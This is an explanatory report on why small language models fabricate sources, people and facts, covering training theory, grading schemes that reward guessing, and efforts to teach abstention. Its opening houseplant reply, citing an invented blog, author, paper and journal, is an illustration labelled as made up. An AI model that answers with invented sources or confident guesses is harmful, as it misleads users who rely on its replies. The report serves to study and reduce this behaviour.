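# Fabricated content from small language models: invented sources, people and facts across writing, estimation and arithmetic

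## What fabricated content is and what a small language model is

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The largest run in data centres and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, while the smallest fit on a phone. Models of every size sometimes answer with confident detail that has no basis, such as a book nobody wrote or an expert who does not exist. Researchers call this hallucination, and fabrication is the kind in which the model invents something outright.

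Suppose someone asks a small model, running on a laptop with no web connection, for a source on whether houseplants clean indoor air. The reply below was written to illustrate the pattern and does not come from an experiment.

> A good place to start is "What Your Ferns Are Really Breathing" (14 March 2019), a post by Elena Hartwood on the blog *Rooms in Leaf*. Hartwood, an environmental engineer, has spent twelve years measuring air quality in private homes. Her post builds on NASA's 1994 houseplant study and on Hartwood and Lindqvist (2017), "Foliage Density and Household Air", *Journal of Domestic Botany*. Most households notice cleaner air within two weeks.

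The blog, the post, Hartwood, Lindqvist, their paper and the journal are all invented. So are the date and the twelve-year career. The date can't be corrected, because there is no post. The NASA study is real, but the reply gives the wrong year. NASA published it in 1989, so a reader can fix the error by changing the year. The last sentence is an unsupported claim. A survey of households might show that it is true, but nothing in the request or the reply supports it. The NASA study probably does the most harm, because a reader who has heard of it will be more likely to believe the rest.

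### How a model comes to write such a thing

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights, which start out random. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more likely.

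Some next words remain unpredictable however long a model trains. Scott Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026) gives the example of a sentence about going out with "my friend Mr." followed by a blank. A surname has to come next, but nothing in the sentence settles which, and "Smith" is about the best guess anyone can make. The model learns from examples of fluent writing, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining texts carry no labels marking statements as true or false. The model can easily learn that a byline follows a blog title or that a career follows a name, but which name belongs to which post mostly follows no pattern.

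After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce three more, as if continuing a worksheet. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests paired with good replies, and often on ratings of its own replies. Because of this training, the model responds to a request for a source with text that looks like a source. Developers can also use this stage to teach the model to say that it does not know, though their training and grading methods often reward guessing instead.

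### What counts as small

People measure a model's size by its number of parameters, each of which takes up memory. At the usual precision of 16 bits, a parameter needs two bytes, so 27 billion parameters need 54 gigabytes. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) reports that a good 4-bit build of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 18 gigabytes and that the company's own 1-bit version takes 3.9, which is small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro. Whether a model runs on a phone is therefore no longer a good guide to its parameter count.

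There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, puts small models below 3 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines them as models that run acceptably fast for one user on a common consumer device, which would include most models under 10 billion parameters. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion. *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, sets its limit by memory rather than parameter count, requiring the quantized model and its working memory to fit in 8 gigabytes.

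In this report, a small model has up to about 15 billion parameters. This generous limit includes the models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that researchers often test. At 4 bits per parameter, a 15-billion-parameter model takes up 7.5 gigabytes before any overhead, close to the Artificial Analysis cutoff. Cheap commercial models with "mini", "nano" or "haiku" in their names are small compared with their makers' flagships, but the makers do not publish their sizes, so evidence about them does not automatically apply to an 8-billion-parameter model.

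The most obvious reason to run a small model is that it uses fewer resources. The position paper on agentic AI estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. A model on the user's own machine also works offline and need not send what the user types to another company, though *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out that logs, telemetry and an unsecured disk can still leak it. Many people use small models without having chosen to. *As We May Search* (2026) notes that Google's Chrome browser ships with Gemini Nano for summarizing text locally, and that Apple runs its own models on its devices.

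A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up, and a model with fewer weights holds less of it. OpenAI reported that its o4-mini, a commercial model of undisclosed size, did worse than larger OpenAI models on questions about people. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, OpenAI called this expected, because smaller models know less about the world and "tend to hallucinate more". OpenAI has also argued that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. If asked a question in Māori, a model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to work out how far to trust what it knows. These statements are compatible because a small model lacks the answer more often, but what it does then depends on how its developers trained it.

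Small models seem to get the form of an answer right more often than its content. The developer's account in *Less Is More* lists ways in which small models failed when asked for output in JSON, a rigid format that other software can read. Some failures broke the format. Others were valid JSON with the wrong values in it, the same kind of error as in the houseplant reply.

### Error, lying and fiction

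A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its input or in the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation, describes hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". The definition here is slightly wider because it also includes unsupported statements, such as the claim about the two weeks. The word "plausible" excludes garbled text and spelling mistakes, which nobody would take for information.

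It can be hard to distinguish inventing a thing from misdescribing a real one. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of them running a small model, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave a different wrong title and year. DeepSeek's answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. For most purposes this is a fabrication, because no such dissertation exists, although one could call it a wrong detail, since Kalai is real and did write a dissertation. A useful test is whether the thing described would remain after the errors were corrected. The NASA study would remain with its date corrected, but nothing would be left of Hartwood's biography.

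Lying requires an intent to deceive, and a false reply is not evidence of that intent. Alexander nearly called his essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", citing research in which internal signals associated with deception were active while a model was hallucinating. Friends talked him out of it by arguing that the model has no better answer and "John Smith" really is its best guess. A reader in the discussion at Astral Codex Ten cited studies in which people's brain activity differed between true and false memories, even though they said both were true. So a difference in internal signals does not show that a person or a model knows an answer is false.

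If the user had asked for a short story about a blogger who measures air in people's homes, Elena Hartwood would be a character and the reply would be a good one. The same words are a fabrication when the user wanted a source. A request for a blog post is harder to classify when it doesn't say whether the anecdotes and byline should be real.

### With and without a source to hand

The dissertation question is a closed-book task, meaning the model must answer only from knowledge stored in its parameters. In a grounded task, the request includes the needed information, as when a user pastes in a report and asks for a summary. Models can still invent content in grounded tasks. In May 2025 Willison gave GPT-4.1 mini, another commercial model of undisclosed size, a test file of two blank pages, one white and one black, and asked it to describe the images. It described a stylized red maple leaf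 and the silhouette of a seated cat. The full-sized GPT-4.1 reported one white page and one black one. This was a single informal trial, but GPT-4.1 mini's answer can't be explained as a misreading because the pages were blank.

A model that lacks the information can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Models often answer anyway, even when they are allowed to abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all in the requested day-and-month format but all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

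Abstaining at the right moments depends on calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration is different from accuracy. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that knows very little can be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

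Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, observe that current models are fluent by default, so a smooth sentence is not evidence of knowledge. They count a reply as confident whenever it does not openly express doubt. This criterion concerns only the wording, which may not match the model's underlying probabilities.

### Contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world

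Researchers usually divide false replies into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues define intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the user's prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word in the prompt has only one. Extrinsic hallucinations, such as a wrong birthday, contradict the training data or external reality.

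*HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), draws the second distinction differently. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, whether or not the output is true. By this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has a factuality problem but is not hallucinating. Bang and colleagues separate the two because teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, so the two problems need different fixes and different tests. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so *HalluLens* takes questions from Wikipedia, which Bang and colleagues assume most advanced models have trained on, and also asks about animals and products that do not exist.

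Papers also disagree on how to classify fabrications in summaries. For example, a model might add a quotation that appears nowhere in the article it is summarizing. The early surveys, as Kim and colleagues describe them, used "intrinsic" only for contradictions of the source. They would call the quotation extrinsic because the source cannot verify it. Bang and colleagues would call it intrinsic, because they also apply that term to material missing from the source. Figures for "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore not be comparable across papers. It is clearer to ask whether a reply conflicts with the prompt or with the world.

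For outright fabrication, the choice usually makes little difference. Elena Hartwood doesn't exist, and presumably she isn't in the training data either. The choice does matter when other people made the thing up first. In December 2024, Google's AI-written search summary included a false claim that the Disney film *Encanto* was getting a sequel, with a release date, based on a fan site for imaginary sequels. The claim matched the input, and after some pushback Willison agreed that this was not a classic hallucination, in which the false material comes from the model's own weights.

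### The dispute over the word

Cases like that one led Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking claims online, to call the term "nearly worthless" in a September 2025 post that Willison quoted with approval. He argued that it first described a specific oddity, models making things up with no source behind them, and that people then began to apply it to any error or imperfect summary. His example was Google's AI search mode, which sometimes misjudged whether a photograph was genuine. The wrong answers accurately summarized misinformation on the web, and the system looked further when prompted to weigh the evidence for and against.

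Caulfield is right that the difference matters to anyone fixing the problem. More searching can correct a summary of a bad web page, but for *Rooms in Leaf* it can only show that no such thing exists. Research also supports his point that the term "hallucination" is used loosely. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

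Alexander's objection is almost the opposite. Caulfield called the original behaviour mostly unlike anything humans do, but Alexander thinks "hallucination" misleads by making it sound alien. He prefers "shameless guesses", and imagines a pupil who has not studied, writing that Thomas Edison invented the cotton gin in 1910 and citing the historian John Smith's *The Invention Of The Cotton Gin For Dummies*. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to hand that in. The comparison rightly treats true and false answers as products of the same process, with no separate malfunction behind the false ones. It also explains why the invented historian has such an ordinary name. It fits the reader's experience less well, because people usually give some sign when they are guessing and the houseplant reply contains none.

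Others object to the "hallucination" metaphor itself. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* contrasts chatbots with Macbeth, who sees a dagger because his normally reliable perception has failed. A chatbot perceives nothing, and no step in its writing checks for truth, so the article uses "bullshitting" instead. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* for that term, which clinicians use for false memories that fill a gap without any intent to deceive.

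Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general word and use "confabulation" in a narrower sense that can be tested. When a model gets a question wrong, they rephrase it, vary the instructions and change the settings that control how the software picks tokens, without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. This label is provisional, since another rephrasing might still produce the right answer. The test also assumes that the question has a right answer, and a question about a person who never existed has none, except that the person never existed.

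An earlier survey that they cite found that about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication". The term suits Elena Hartwood and her blog well, but it doesn't suit a wrong digit in a long multiplication, which is one reason to keep using the looser word too.

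## How training produces a model that guesses

A language model cannot store most of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose 8 billion parameters take up about 32 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion tokens of training text take up about 7 terabytes, more than 200 times as much. A model can learn a pattern such as grammar once and reuse it, but it has to store each blogger's name or birthday separately or lose it.

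### How many facts fit in a small model

Researchers measure a model's storage in bits. Choosing between two equally likely answers takes one bit, and picking one city out of 200 takes about 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much there was to learn. Each person had a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Excluding names, these facts come to 47.6 bits per person.

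Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters all levelled off at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. If the same ratios hold at 1 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest of these models, a model that size could hold 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, after 1,000 appearances per fact. That is enough for about 42 million of the invented people, or 21 million at 100 appearances per fact. Quantizing the trained models to 8 bits per parameter barely reduced what they stored, but quantizing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter, or about 15 million people in a 1-billion-parameter model.

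These are best cases, because the models were trained only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one and showed each useful fact 100 times, storage of useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they showed each fact 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Junk in the training text therefore reduces storage of rare facts the most. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss at 100 showings from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

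A model can also store a fact without being able to use it. In earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models that saw each biography in only one wording could memorize it word for word and still answer almost no questions about it.

Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens, which carry no meaning, and measured how much the trained models helped in compressing those strings. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give a 1-billion-parameter model 3.6 billion bits. That is a long extrapolation, since the models in their published capacity measurements had at most about 7 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels. All three experiments found that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The number of bits per parameter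 varies with what the experimenters count and how they train the models, so "a few billion bits" is about as precise as an estimate for a 1-billion-parameter model can be.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorize individual passages until they reach their capacity. Given more text than they can memorize, they memorize less of each passage and learn more general patterns. A model in that state could well produce something like the houseplant reply.

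Tests of finished models show the same dependence on size. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts, from famous to very obscure, that nobody could work out by reasoning. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Li's published figures imply a score of roughly 24% for a typical model with 1 billion parameters and 40% for one with 10 billion.

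Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no statistically detectable gain in knowledge over time once size was taken into account. But Li cites an estimate that the reasoning ability developers get out of each parameter has doubled about every three and a half months. A small model from 2026 may therefore reason far better than a 2023 model of the same size while knowing about as much.

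The gap is easy to see within a single model family, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on Arabic and English models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners, also gives the Qwen3.5 models' results on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions, mostly about little-known facts. The counts below are calculated from the report's published rates and cover models that did little or no thinking before they answered.

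| Qwen3.5 model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 35 | 956 | 9 |
| 4 billion | 80 | 917 | 3 |
| 9 billion | 101 | 897 | 2 |
| 397 billion | 527 | 473 | 0 |

Letting the 9-billion-parameter model think at length raised its number of correct answers to only 114. Limited storage explains why the small models lacked so many answers, but it doesn't explain why they so rarely declined to answer.

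### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, will state some falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true. The proof links writing a valid statement to recognizing one.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject and sort them into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random from E. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Nobody actually gives the model this quiz, but any language model could take it, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then show that

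err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that a statement written by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the model labels wrongly. The letters stand for "Is it valid?"
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. It is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
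- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements that the model would label valid. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the distribution behind the training text.

The 2 comes from errors making up half the quiz. Suppose the model accepts a tenth of all possible errors as valid. This adds 5 percentage points to err_iiv. But each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them at least 10% of the time, which is twice the 5 points.

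Suppose the model also rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution, which adds another 5 points to err_iiv. If δ is zero, the model gives everything it rejects a total probability of 10%. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of probability, and errors make up the rest of the 10%. The model now gets 10% of the quiz wrong, and nearly 20% of what it writes is errors.

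The bound is only informative if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions, and training pushes the parameters towards such improvements. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be very large because the training text contains many other sentences. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, a large model of undisclosed size, are consistent with this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards it for good answers.

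### The birthday example

A question about a person's birthday has one right date, 364 wrong ones, and the valid reply "I don't know". If the training text never mentions the birthday, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the wrong ones. This happens more often when the text leaves out more people's birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing from the facts that the text mentions exactly once.

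The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. Then about a fifth of the next batch of statements will probably concern people who have not come up yet. A calibrated base model will produce dates for these people about as often as the training text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. The model should therefore err on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The share of facts that appear once is used only to estimate how often unseen people will come up. The model may have memorized some of those facts, and its errors come from the people it has never seen.

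The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training statements about facts seen once, N is the number of training statements, and |E| is the number of possible wrong answers per question. For 100 million statements and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 20% minus corrections of 0.5 and 1.5 points, or about 18%. For 1 million statements, the last correction grows to almost 12 points and the minimum drops below 8%, so the simple rule is reliable only for large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model could have an error rate close to the one the rule gives, so 20% is close to the best result a calibrated model can achieve.

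None of these terms depends on the model's size. Small models have a further problem, which Kalai and colleagues discuss under the heading of poor models. They replace err_iiv with the lowest quiz error that any setting of the model's parameters could achieve. Their example is the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", it can't use the "She" or "He" that began the sentence, so it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" half the time. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on more birthdays than it can store has a similar problem, even if each birthday appeared many times in the text. Its error rate can therefore be far above the share of facts that appeared only once.

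Reasoning in writing before answering can fix some errors of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason this way, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't have, such as a stranger's birthday.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem about once-seen facts assumes that every right answer is random and unrelated to the others. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text, and that the text is free of errors. Relaxing these last three assumptions would mostly raise the error rate. Relaxing the first could lower it, since many real facts are partly predictable. For example, someone who studied in Oslo is more likely than most people to have been born in Norway, so a model can use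 where a person studied to help predict where they were born.

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines an earlier version of this result, which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. The basic form of their bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually guarantees nothing, which leaves open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucinations. To avoid this, Kalai and Vempala added a regularity assumption, roughly that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. *Innovation* treats whether hallucinations occur and how often they occur as separate questions. This matters for small models too, because "20% seen once, 20% wrong" is a claim about the rate, and the rate depends more on what the facts are like than the existence of hallucinations does.

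The theorem's most important limit is that it covers base models, whereas the public mostly uses instruction-tuned ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a common claim. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. However, pretraining rewards imitating ordinary text, which this program would fail to do. Later training doesn't require that imitation, so there must be another reason why models keep guessing.

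### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and zero by declining. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and declines the rest scores 40%. A model that knows the same 400 answers but guesses at the other 600, getting 60 right, scores 46%, although it has also made 540 false statements. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine used this kind of grading and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

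Li's test also uses this kind of grading, and it seems to have penalized caution. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model of undisclosed size, scored 47.1%, while the older Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 54.3%. Li notes that such drops coincide with more frequent refusals and thinks the newer models have probably become more reluctant to answer rather than less knowledgeable.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, telling the model what it is, and subtracting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. The average score for answering becomes

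p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle value, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure should answer when t is 0.5, since it gains 0.2 points on average, and decline when t is 0.75, since it would lose 0.6. With a penalty of 1 point, the cautious model in the example keeps its 400 points and the guesser falls to 460 − 540 = −80.

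Stating the threshold removes a dispute about how cautious a model ought to be, because the model can adjust its answers to the penalty. If the threshold isn't stated, a model that suits a penalty of 1 point will do badly under a penalty of 9. Some school exams, such as India's JEE, already work like this, as the American SAT once did.

The arithmetic is indisputable, but its effect on training is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune their models to do well on leaderboards, and that this outweighs other efforts to reduce hallucination. They do not test this by training two otherwise identical models under different grading schemes. The link is most direct when developers use reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers, because the reward then treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same way, as the test does.

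### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Instruction tuning can encourage guessing even without any grading. Suppose a training example asks when an obscure bridge opened and gives the year, which the model has never stored. The model may learn to supply a year whenever someone asks for one, even when it has no basis for it, rather than learn the date the developers meant to teach.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-M, a Google model of undisclosed size, on short factual questions, some of which it could already answer and some of which it could not. It learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucination at first and later increased it. Hallucination increased as the model learned the unfamiliar examples,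 which is a reason to stop training early or leave such examples out.

Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it falls back on the kind of answer that its fine-tuning examples gave to unfamiliar questions. It makes up specific answers if those examples gave specific answers, but tends to say "I don't know" if the examples said that. On this account, a model learns how to respond when it lacks an answer, and developers can change that response with a fairly small part of the training data.

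*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called R-Tuning, in which developers first look for the apparent boundary of what a model knows, then build training examples around it to teach the model to express uncertainty. The examples have to suit the particular model. A 3-billion-parameter model may need to say "I don't know" to a question that a 70-billion-parameter model can answer, so training both on the same examples will teach the smaller one to guess.

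### Copying a larger model

This mismatch is a particular risk for small models because developers often train them on answers written by larger ones. The small model learns to write confident, detailed paragraphs like the larger model's, but without the knowledge that the larger model used to write them.

Gudibande and colleagues (2023) examined the practice in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers to be competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but closed little or none of the gap in factual accuracy, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily.

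Small models have improved a great deal since then, and imitation can teach them real skills. The Jais 3 models were trained partly on 2,180 worked examples in which an AI agent running on MiniMax-M3, a larger model, completed office tasks with Arabic files. On a test of such tasks, Jais 3 models of up to 36 billion parameters scored 15.5 to 38.2 points higher than the models they started from, although other training contributed to the gain. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, started out better than MiniMax-M3 and lost 5 points. *Jais 3* suggests that copying a weaker teacher probably could not improve it.

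A model can learn a procedure for reconciling a spreadsheet once and reuse it, while each fact needs its own space. The Qwen3.5 results in the same report show that a small model can score close to a large one on conversation while knowing far fewer facts. On MT-Bench, which has another language model rate two-turn conversations, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 91 out of 100 and the 397-billion-parameter one scored 98. On SimpleQA-Verified, under the same long-thinking setting, they scored about 8 and 55. This comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation, but it shows that someone judging by conversation alone would see little of the difference in knowledge.

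### Training a model to abstain

Jais 3 is the clearest evidence that a small model doesn't have to guess. The family has six models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Each started as a finished model of the same size from the K2 Horizon family, then went through further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows how the models responded to the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified, again as counts calculated from the published rates.

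| Jais 3 model | Long thinking: right / wrong / declined | Short thinking: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 5 / 195 / 800 | 48 / 927 / 25 |
| 3.7 billion | 22 / 121 / 857 | 62 / 922 / 16 |
| 7 billion | 29 / 154 / 817 | 70 / 926 / 4 |
| 32 billion | 26 / 84 / 890 | 88 / 906 / 6 |
| 36 billion | 14 / 104 / 882 | 84 / 909 / 7 |
| 375 billion | 30 / 63 / 907 | 134 / 861 / 5 |

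With long thinking, every model declined to answer at least 80% of the questions it did not get right. The typical open model in the comparison declined about 4% of them, and two leading commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, declined fewer than 1%. The behaviour largely carried over to an Arabic translation of the questions, where the Jais 3 models declined 68% to 84%, and to a broader English test, AA-Omniscience, where they declined 70% to 86%.

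The training has made the 7-billion-parameter model far more cautious but has done less to help it tell which of its answers are right. In the same table, long thinking cut the model's wrong answers from 926 to 154, but it also cut its right answers from 70 to 29. When the model did answer, it was still wrong about five times out of six. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score −125 with long thinking, which is much better than the −856 it would get with short thinking but worse than the zero it would get for declining every question.

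With short thinking, the models almost stop declining to answer these questions, although their parameters are the same. Anyone who runs a small Jais 3 model in this faster setting will get a model that guesses like most others. The faster setting had a smaller effect on AA-Omniscience, where the models still declined 22% to 62% of the questions they failed to answer correctly.

The Jais team did not isolate the part of training that makes Jais 3 cautious. One candidate is a set of examples in which an agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions that the model had previously got wrong. These could teach a model to treat certain questions as beyond its memory. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, which the report groups with models of about 4 billion parameters, is also cautious on some questions. Of the SimpleQA-Verified questions it did not get right, it declined 83% with long thinking and 96% with short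 thinking. On AA-Omniscience these figures fell to 51% and 18%, so its caution depends much more on the kind of question than Jais 3's does.

Terven and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-14B, a model of about 14 billion parameters, directly to abstain, with long thinking switched off. They told the model a threshold and scored it by a scaled version of the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a right answer scored 0.15, a wrong one scored -0.85 and "I don't know" scored zero. They compared four versions of reinforcement learning, running each three times, and none of the changes brought a consistent gain. The runs were small, with 504 questions each on a single machine, so a larger effort might do better. An earlier method, TruthRL, also gives different rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors, and its developers reported gains with other data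 and settings.

Terven and colleagues got better results by training a separate checker, without changing the answering model. The checker learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct from 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, and the system showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above a threshold. They compared this with using the original model's own judgment of its answers, adjusted to match how often it was right. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, using the checker raised the share of answers shown from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. Out of 1,000 questions, that means roughly 264 right answers instead of 156, with about 45 wrong ones in either case.

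The checker was trained and adjusted using TriviaQA questions. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, it still did better than the model's own judgment but scored below a system that declined every question.

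## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing

The same Jais 3 model guesses in one setting and mostly declines in another, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't determine whether a model guesses. Researchers have therefore looked for the point in the computation where a model shifts towards answering or towards saying "I don't know". In small models, they can often predict which it will do before it writes a word.

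### From the question to the first word

A model calculates its probabilities for the next token in one forward pass through a stack of layers. For each token of the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its output to them. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, has 28 layers and 2,048 of these numbers per token.

In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, for instance from a person's name to the end of the question. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer then processes each token's activations separately. The model relies heavily on these sublayers to recall facts. After the last layer, it converts the activations at the final token into scores called logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to come next.

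Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, use the logits to measure which way a model leans. They collected 17 tokens that open an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. For a question x, the margin is

Δ(x) = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

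A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Suppose someone asks a model who writes the imaginary blog *Rooms in Leaf*. The top answering token is "The", with a logit of 15.5, and the top abstaining token is "I", with a logit of 13.0. The margin is 2.5, so "The" is about 12 times as likely as "I".

Each head and MLP sublayer adds to the activations, so the margin is also the sum of their contributions, provided that the final rescaling step is held fixed. In the example, the early layers might contribute +6.0 and the late ones −3.5. The late layers push towards "I don't know", but too weakly to change the outcome.

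In the ten models Nguyen and colleagues tested, the sign of the margin matched the behaviour of the full reply 97.6% of the time. Most of the exceptions were replies that began with an answer and then changed course. The measure suits short factual questions, but it would work badly for a request to write a personal blog post, because an invented anecdote could easily begin with "I".

### How ten small models lean

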